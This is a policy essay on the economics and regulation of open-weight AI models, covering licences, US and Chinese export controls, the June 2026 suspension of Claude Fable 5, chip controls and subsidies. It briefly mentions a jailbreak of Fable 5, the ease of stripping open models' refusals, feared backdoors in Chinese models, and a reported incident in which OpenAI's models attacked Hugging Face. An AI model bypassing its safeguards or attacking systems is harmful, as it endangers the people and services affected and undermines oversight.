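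Closed companies keep users partly because their models are better at the work. An earlier analysis of OpenRouter data by Tunguz (2025) found that 40 to 50 percent of users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were still using the model a month later. The figure was 25 to 35 percent for both DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, a closed model, so users seem to have stayed because a model was useful and not because it was closed.

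Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude to Kimi K3 partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. They write that the main danger for closed companies is that open-weight models remain good enough at a fraction of the cost, so that customers treat models as interchangeable and profit margins collapse. The 2026 figures do not show this happening to the leading companies, but they cover a year in which demand for AI grew enormously, and price competition usually hurts most when growth slows.

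### Whether publishing weights pays

American closed companies earn far more directly from their models than Chinese open ones do, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Osaji (2026) explains in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that an open-weight developer has less to sell, so it has to keep its costs low. On OpenRouter, companies based in the United States serve 44 percent of the tokens for Chinese-built models. These hosts receive the money for that computing, and the developer gets nothing unless it has a separate agreement with the host.

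Open-weight developers can still earn money if they run their own models more cheaply than anyone else, as DeepSeek tries to do. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the second week of November 2026, four times as many as two months earlier. DeepSeek then ran short of computing power. From 16 November it capped the length of conversations and the daily use of people who don't pay, so that it could serve API customers.

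DeepSeek's popularity has also attracted investors. The company took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan, and it raised about 100 billion more in October. The two rounds total more than $20 billion, and the largest part is reportedly for data centres. The funding shows that investors expect DeepSeek to make money, but it is not evidence that the company already does.

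Other Chinese developers have changed their prices often, which suggests that they are still looking for a way to make money. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that over six months they cut API prices by as much as 99 percent and began to charge more at busy times. At least one now charges frontier prices for what it considers a frontier model. The House committees believe that the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and survive on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. DeepSeek may be an exception if its prices recover its hardware costs, as Liang reportedly told investors, but those costs exclude research and salaries.

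A company can also give away the model and charge for everything around it. Lawfare compares open weights to the cheap telecoms equipment that China once sold to developing countries. The weights cost almost nothing, but a government that adopts them still needs chips, cloud services and support, which are far more expensive. Chinese companies profit if it buys these from China, but not if it runs the model on an American cloud, as Airbnb does. Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, says it is still uncertain whether business strategies built on open weights will last.

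Customers have gained most reliably from open-weight models. On OpenRouter, 77 percent of requests go to a model that more than one company serves, so hosts have to compete for the work. Companies that sell closed models have responded with cheaper ones, such as OpenAI's Luna, which was the second most used model on OpenRouter in early September. Even businesses that don't use open-weight models probably pay less because those models exist.

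### How companies changed course after DeepSeek

Baidu, the Chinese search company, made one of the sharpest reversals. In 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that closed models would stay ahead and had the better business model. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1, Baidu promised to publish its next generation of models, and at the end of June it released the weights of the Ernie 4.5 family. Baidu earns its money from advertising and cloud services, and once DeepSeek was giving away a strong model, it had little hope of charging much for Ernie. Publishing the weights therefore gave up little revenue and brought back some attention from developers, which is part of what companies behind the leaders gain from openness.

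OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 with closed weights two days later. Its strategy was to offer people who wanted to run a model privately an alternative to DeepSeek and Alibaba, while still charging for its best model, GPT-5. The gpt-oss models competed mainly with other free models and hardly at all with GPT-5, so releasing them put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk.

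Meta went from open to closed models and then settled on a mixture. Its flagships are closed, and its open models are either smaller, like Muse Glimmer, or older. It kept Muse Spark closed for about six months, from April to October 2026, and published the weights only once the stronger Muse Wonder was out. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models younger than that, so if Meta's customers behave like Anthropic's, Muse Spark had already earned most of its lifetime revenue when Meta published the weights. Publishing late costs a company much less than publishing on the first day, and users still get a useful model.

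Several American companies have started publishing large models since R1. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, with 975 billion weights and a licence that allows commercial use. Amazon has released Ergo, and Tunguz mentions that Arcee, a small laboratory, has recently gained ground on OpenRouter. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the only American open-weight model in 一色's top ten, and customers could use it for free. Amazon and Nvidia profit when people run more models, but Thinking Machines and Arcee have no cloud or chip business and must earn money from services around their models.

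American developers of open-weight models still trail their Chinese competitors. In the latest ranking the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. An American alternative is worth most to customers who cannot use Chinese models, such as federal contractors and banks with cautious lawyers. They might accept a somewhat weaker model, and its developer could charge them for support.

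Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, even though Qwen is the family that developers adapt most. One reason may be that wide use of open models doesn't necessarily earn Alibaba money. Airbnb, for example, relies on Qwen every day and pays Alibaba nothing for it. Alibaba does sell cloud computing, and its cloud revenue from outside customers recently grew by 67 percent. A flagship that people can use only through Alibaba brings more customers to that cloud. But the decision also followed Beijing's proposed export ban on AI hacking tools, so money may not have been the only reason.

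Developers can also publish the weights and limit who may use them for free. Meta did this before R1. Since 2023, its Llama licence has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the model's name in their products, but the lower thresholds covered many more companies. More recent licences go further, and the House committees say that some now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

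A revenue limit in a licence lets a developer give its model to students, researchers and startups and still charge the companies that profit most from it. It also reduces the independence that attracted large companies to open weights. The committees see the new licences as evidence that China plans to raise prices once customers depend on its models. But a developer with high costs and little revenue would add a limit even without that plan, and the French company Mistral has one too.

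The clauses are hard to enforce. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product, and outsiders may never learn where it came from, as nearly happened with Composer 2. Large public companies are the most likely to pay, because they have lawyers who read licences and customers who ask questions. A new licence covers only new releases, so companies that downloaded an earlier version can keep using it on the old terms. The developer has to offer something clearly better before it can charge them.

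## What governments have done and proposed

Licences restrict only the users who choose to obey them, so some of the pressure to control open-weight models has moved to governments. Officials and legislators have concentrated on four policies: testing strong models before release, restricting models from particular countries, controlling the chips used to train them, and funding open models at home. Many of the legal tools they have turned to come from export control, which works better for physical equipment than for files that anyone can copy.

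### Why published weights escape export controls

On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the outgoing Biden administration issued the first American export rule on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, planned to require licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted models whose weights are freely available to the public, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

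*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that export controls built to slow China's AI development exempted most open-source AI. This exemption follows from how export law works. A company must get a licence before sending a privately held item abroad, and the government can refuse. Software that the public can already obtain falls outside the rules, an exception that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects to the constitutional protection of free speech. Model weights are therefore no longer subject to the controls once a developer uploads them for everyone.

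To control an open-weight release, the government would have to stop the developer from publishing or make every download site verify its users' identities. Just Security argues that such checks would defeat the purpose of open access and hold back American developers, while doing little about misuse inside the country. American law also does not directly bind a developer in Beijing who publishes weights trained in China.

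*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government keeps some power over chips, cloud companies that host models, what its agencies and contractors buy, and its own developers before they publish, but almost none over someone who already has a copy of a model's weights.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it had "stifled American innovation". The withdrawal removed the only export category written for model weights. When the government wanted to restrict a model quickly thirteen months later, it had to rely on older rules.

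### The June 2026 export order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the strongest models before release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 a week later. Officials had told the company that the launch would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Researchers at Amazon and five other companies then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

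The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Administration officials said the method opened up the full hacking abilities of the restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

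On Friday 12 June officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details, according to a person close to the company. A senior official said the company had been reckless and had dismissed the government's concerns, which Anthropic's side denies. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received an order to block access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for all customers.

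The next day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and promised to release its weights under the MIT License within the week. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said that "the path to AGI must never be enclosed by high walls", according to Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026). Z.ai must have finished training the model before the order, so the order cannot have caused it, but it did draw attention to the release. Chang, in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*, reports that the company's shares closed 32.8 percent higher on the Monday, at HK$1,457. On 22 June they touched HK$2,980, about 2.7 times their price before the order (1,457 / 1.328 ≈ 1,097). The model itself surely caused some of that rise, and the shares had been climbing steeply since January.

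The Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic accepted: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

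### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had issued it through a confidential letter telling one company that it now needed a licence. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners.

American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code, and the Commerce Department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that users can extract the technology from the model's answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules do not count sharing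 the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, saw at least a "facially plausible" legal framework in a Lawfare article.

On either reading, export law applies more clearly to weights than to model access. Giving a foreigner a closed model's weights is probably an export, but publishing the same weights on a public website may put them outside the rules.

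### What each side took from June

Administration officials treated the episode as proof that they could make a careless company listen. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a law with a transparent and fair process. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard.

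Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who criticize the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that Washington had taught foreign governments and businesses that access to American AI could vanish overnight. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day after GLM-5.2 appeared, and a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised its new system as free of export-control risk. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence, but Rio could not have built its model in two days, so only the timing of its release and Sakana's advertising could have been a response.

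In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real but argued that unpredictable restrictions pushed customers towards Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They asked for public standards, a right to reply for the companies affected, and a way to tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability.

The available figures do not show customers leaving Anthropic. Its share of spending on Vercel's gateway held up through the summer even as open-weight models took far more of the tokens, so customers may have added open models without dropping Claude. Prices and new releases such as Kimi K3 could explain the growth in open-weight use just as well. Foreign governments buy on longer cycles than startups, so a loss of trust among them would not show up in two months of gateway data.

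People who favour closed weights can read the same events differently. The government saw what it believed was a danger and had the model taken offline the same day. The order would have achieved nothing if Fable 5 had been an open-weight model. The June events therefore showed why a recall power is useful and why customers dislike depending on a model that can be recalled.

### Testing models by what they can do

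A rule based on capability would depend on what a model can do, such as build attacks on well-defended software, regardless of who made it or how it reaches users. Amodei has proposed such a rule, with exemptions for weaker models. It suits open weights in one respect, because a bad test result can make a difference only before the weights are published. Existing rules only partly follow this approach, as Graylin and Rosenwasser's comparison helps to show.

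| Place | What developers must do | Status | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Offer strong models to the government for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary, under the June 2026 order | Reportedly left out |
| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 | Same duties as closed models |
| European Union | Assess risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents, for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Covered if capable enough |
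| China | Pass a security assessment and register public services | In force, with over 700 models registered by the end of 2025 | Covered when a company offers them to the public |

The White House's framework for carrying out the June order was due on 1 August. It reportedly excludes open-weight models, so the government would not routinely review the models it could least control after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that they should not be exempt from review, because their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks too.

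An exclusion has a practical defence. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models and would be very unlikely to hand them to Washington for a month. Without it, the burden would fall mainly on companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Thinking Machines, whose models are weaker. However, evaluators can sometimes test models early without any law. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights, though they could not have stopped the release.

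The standard that models must meet matters as much as which models are covered. In June the government acted in response to a jailbreak. Every open-weight model would fail by that standard, because anyone can remove its refusals. Testers would have to measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. A developer cannot build one into weights that other people hold, so such a law would in effect ban publishing open-weight models unless it exempted them.

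Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for the companies that build on them. Developers are exempt from both duties if they publish the model's weights and information about its design, and if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

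R1, the model that started this debate, would have kept its exemption under that threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight per token, so V3's main run used about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), a third of the threshold, and R1's extra training added little. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures computation rather than danger, and a developer with efficient methods or distilled data can build a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

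The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This would work on a service reached through an API but do little about copies on European computers. The Commission could also fine the developer, though a company with no European business might not pay.

As Graylin and Rosenwasser argue, China's registration system shows that a government can require assessment before release without stopping a fast-moving industry. But much of the assessment concerns political content, and the rule covers services offered to the public, not whether foreigners may download the weights.

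### Restricting models by country of origin

In July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude, the administration considered sanctions on Chinese makers of open models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were "on the table", and there was also a proposal to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. This talk provoked the letters from the startups and from Nvidia's coalition.

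Existing sanctions have done little to stop people from using free models. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. The listing makes it hard for American companies to sell to Z.ai but does not forbid anyone to use the models it gives away. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open models within a week of its release. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a law under which the government would name Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models and consider blacklisting them or using emergency economic powers against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Those powers could bar payments to a developer but would be harder to apply to free weights, because the statute behind them protects "informational materials", and publishers would surely argue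 that weights qualify.

Restrictions on hosts would have a larger effect. Most people cannot run a model as large as GLM-5.2, so if American clouds had to drop Chinese models, use by law-abiding companies would fall sharply. Use by attackers would fall much less, since a state or a criminal group can run the models on foreign servers or buy access from DeepSeek. Enforcers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor built Composer 2 from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to write some of the training data for an American model.

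Supporters of restrictions worry about security flaws as well as misuse. Senator Cotton's office told Lutnick that Chinese models write worse and less secure code for American users, and that their makers may have planted backdoors that audits would struggle to find. These concerns matter because defence contractors write software with Cursor. They are a good reason to keep such models away from weapons and power grids, but a weaker reason to ban a chatbot that answers guests' questions about bookings.

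By November the proposals in Congress had become more selective. Already in July the chairmen of two House committees had written to DoorDash that they wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses, as a release from the House Homeland Security Committee shows. Their report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. Yeni Şafak lists the main restrictions:

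- Federal agencies and their contractors, when doing government work, should not use Chinese models. The government already keeps DeepSeek off civilian agencies' systems.
- Operators of critical infrastructure should remove Chinese models from sensitive functions.
- Nobody should spend federal cybersecurity grants on them.

The government can enforce these measures because it is the customer or funder and can demand to know what a supplier uses. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen rightly add that models will be harder to trace than equipment, since a company can adapt and rename them, but models can also be much cheaper to replace. DoorDash expected to replace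 most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the exact security risk, since it warns of dangers that ordinary tests might miss, which could be said of any AI system. The recommendations also face a change of power, as both chairmen are Republicans and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, responded on 2 December by urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing in part that they lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026). In August, BSA had proposed in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that federal buyers judge products on performance and security, and that responsibility depend on how an organisation uses a model, not on how the developer released it. In July, BSA (2026) had asked the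 government to remove limits on foreign open-source components from a draft purchasing clause. Its members build on both open and closed models and want to keep that choice.

Holding users responsible for their conduct works well for a company like Airbnb, which has a legal department and a reputation to protect, but does little against Vapor Panda. BSA's principle therefore supports leaving ordinary business use alone, but does not settle whether a developer should publish a model that can build attacks.

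### China's support for open release, and its limits

The Chinese government has encouraged open release as national policy. According to the foreword of the House report, the State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The chairmen also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen interpret this as a plan to make other countries dependent.

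In October 2026, however, the Chinese government drafted export limits on "world-leading" models. It also proposed a ban on exporting AI hacking tools, after which Tencent, Moonshot AI and Alibaba grew more cautious about what they release. Export limits are compatible with encouraging open releases if Beijing wants foreigners to depend on good Chinese models while it keeps the best at home. But the two policies conflict for any company that releases its best model to advertise itself.

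An export limit on weights can work only as a limit on publishing, because a file on a public website is available in every country at once. Beijing, unlike Washington, has the authority to impose that limit on Chinese developers. If China enforced the draft strictly, it could keep the strongest Chinese models from Americans more completely than an American ban would. These are the models that House Homeland Security Committee investigators fear Americans will come to need. Copies already downloaded would stay in use, however, and the effect would depend heavily on who decides which models are world-leading. A narrow definition might cover one or two models a year, and a developer could avoid it by publishing a few months late.

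### Controlling chips

Chip controls avoid the problem of copying because chips, unlike model weights, can't be duplicated as files. They limit the size of the models Chinese developers can train and the number of users they can serve. They don't restrict access to published weights, and they slow the development of harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

American policy on chips has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. That is about 430 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3, which were 2,048 of a weaker type. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since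 stopped H200 deliveries to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing had discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, to build up demand for Chinese chips.

Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November and a week later blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. Some members of Congress want to go further by adding chip provisions to the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties support the idea. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* also backs the MATCH Act, which would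 seek matching restrictions from allies and act alone to close the remaining gaps, and the SCALE Act, which would tie exports to what China can make itself.

GLM-5.2 is the best evidence against relying on chip controls alone. Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Huawei processors and no Nvidia ones. If so, a blacklisted company came within about six months of the American frontier on Chinese hardware. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* cites an estimate by the Council on Foreign Relations that a newer Huawei chip runs models at about 60 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a forecast that the best American chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls pushed China to build a cheaper system of its own and give it away. The record also fits the view that Chinese laboratories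 would now be level with American ones if they had had unlimited Nvidia chips, since nobody can observe what would have happened.

A shortage in November forced DeepSeek to cap free users, which suggests that computing power still constrains the company. A tighter supply of computing power would raise the price of Chinese APIs and slow the development of new models, but it would not prevent American cloud providers from serving the current ones.

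### Paying for open models at home

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the most favorable official position on open weights. It said that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards, and it let developers decide whether to publish their models. To encourage open models, it proposed making computing power easier for startups and academics to get, and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticizes governments that promote openness for leaving most of its risks unaddressed.

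The House report goes further on funding, recommending a national initiative that would give qualified American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to closed models' output for training, with federal agencies as guaranteed customers. It also suggests a prize contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Uren thinks this is the best idea in the report, because attempts to hold back Chinese labs have not worked as hoped. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that policies that hinder domestic open developers would be the greatest threat to that leadership.

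Unlike a ban, a subsidy gives customers an alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether American organisations are being forced to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. A good American model would help agencies, defence contractors and cautious banks first, since they have the strongest reasons to avoid Chinese weights.

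Subsidised models would be difficult to keep competitive. Customers told the committees that they choose on cost, speed, performance and flexibility, so a subsidised model six months behind the Chinese ones would win few customers outside government. Epoch AI found that final training runs use less than half of AI companies' research computing, so a programme that paid only for those runs would leave developers to fund most of the research computing. The programme would also have to pay again for each new generation of models.

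An American open-weight model is also as available in China as in the United States. Chinese companies could adapt it, and hackers could remove its refusals. But a government that funds such models can require tests for dangerous abilities as a condition of the money and see the results before anyone publishes the weights, a power it lacks over DeepSeek or Z.ai.
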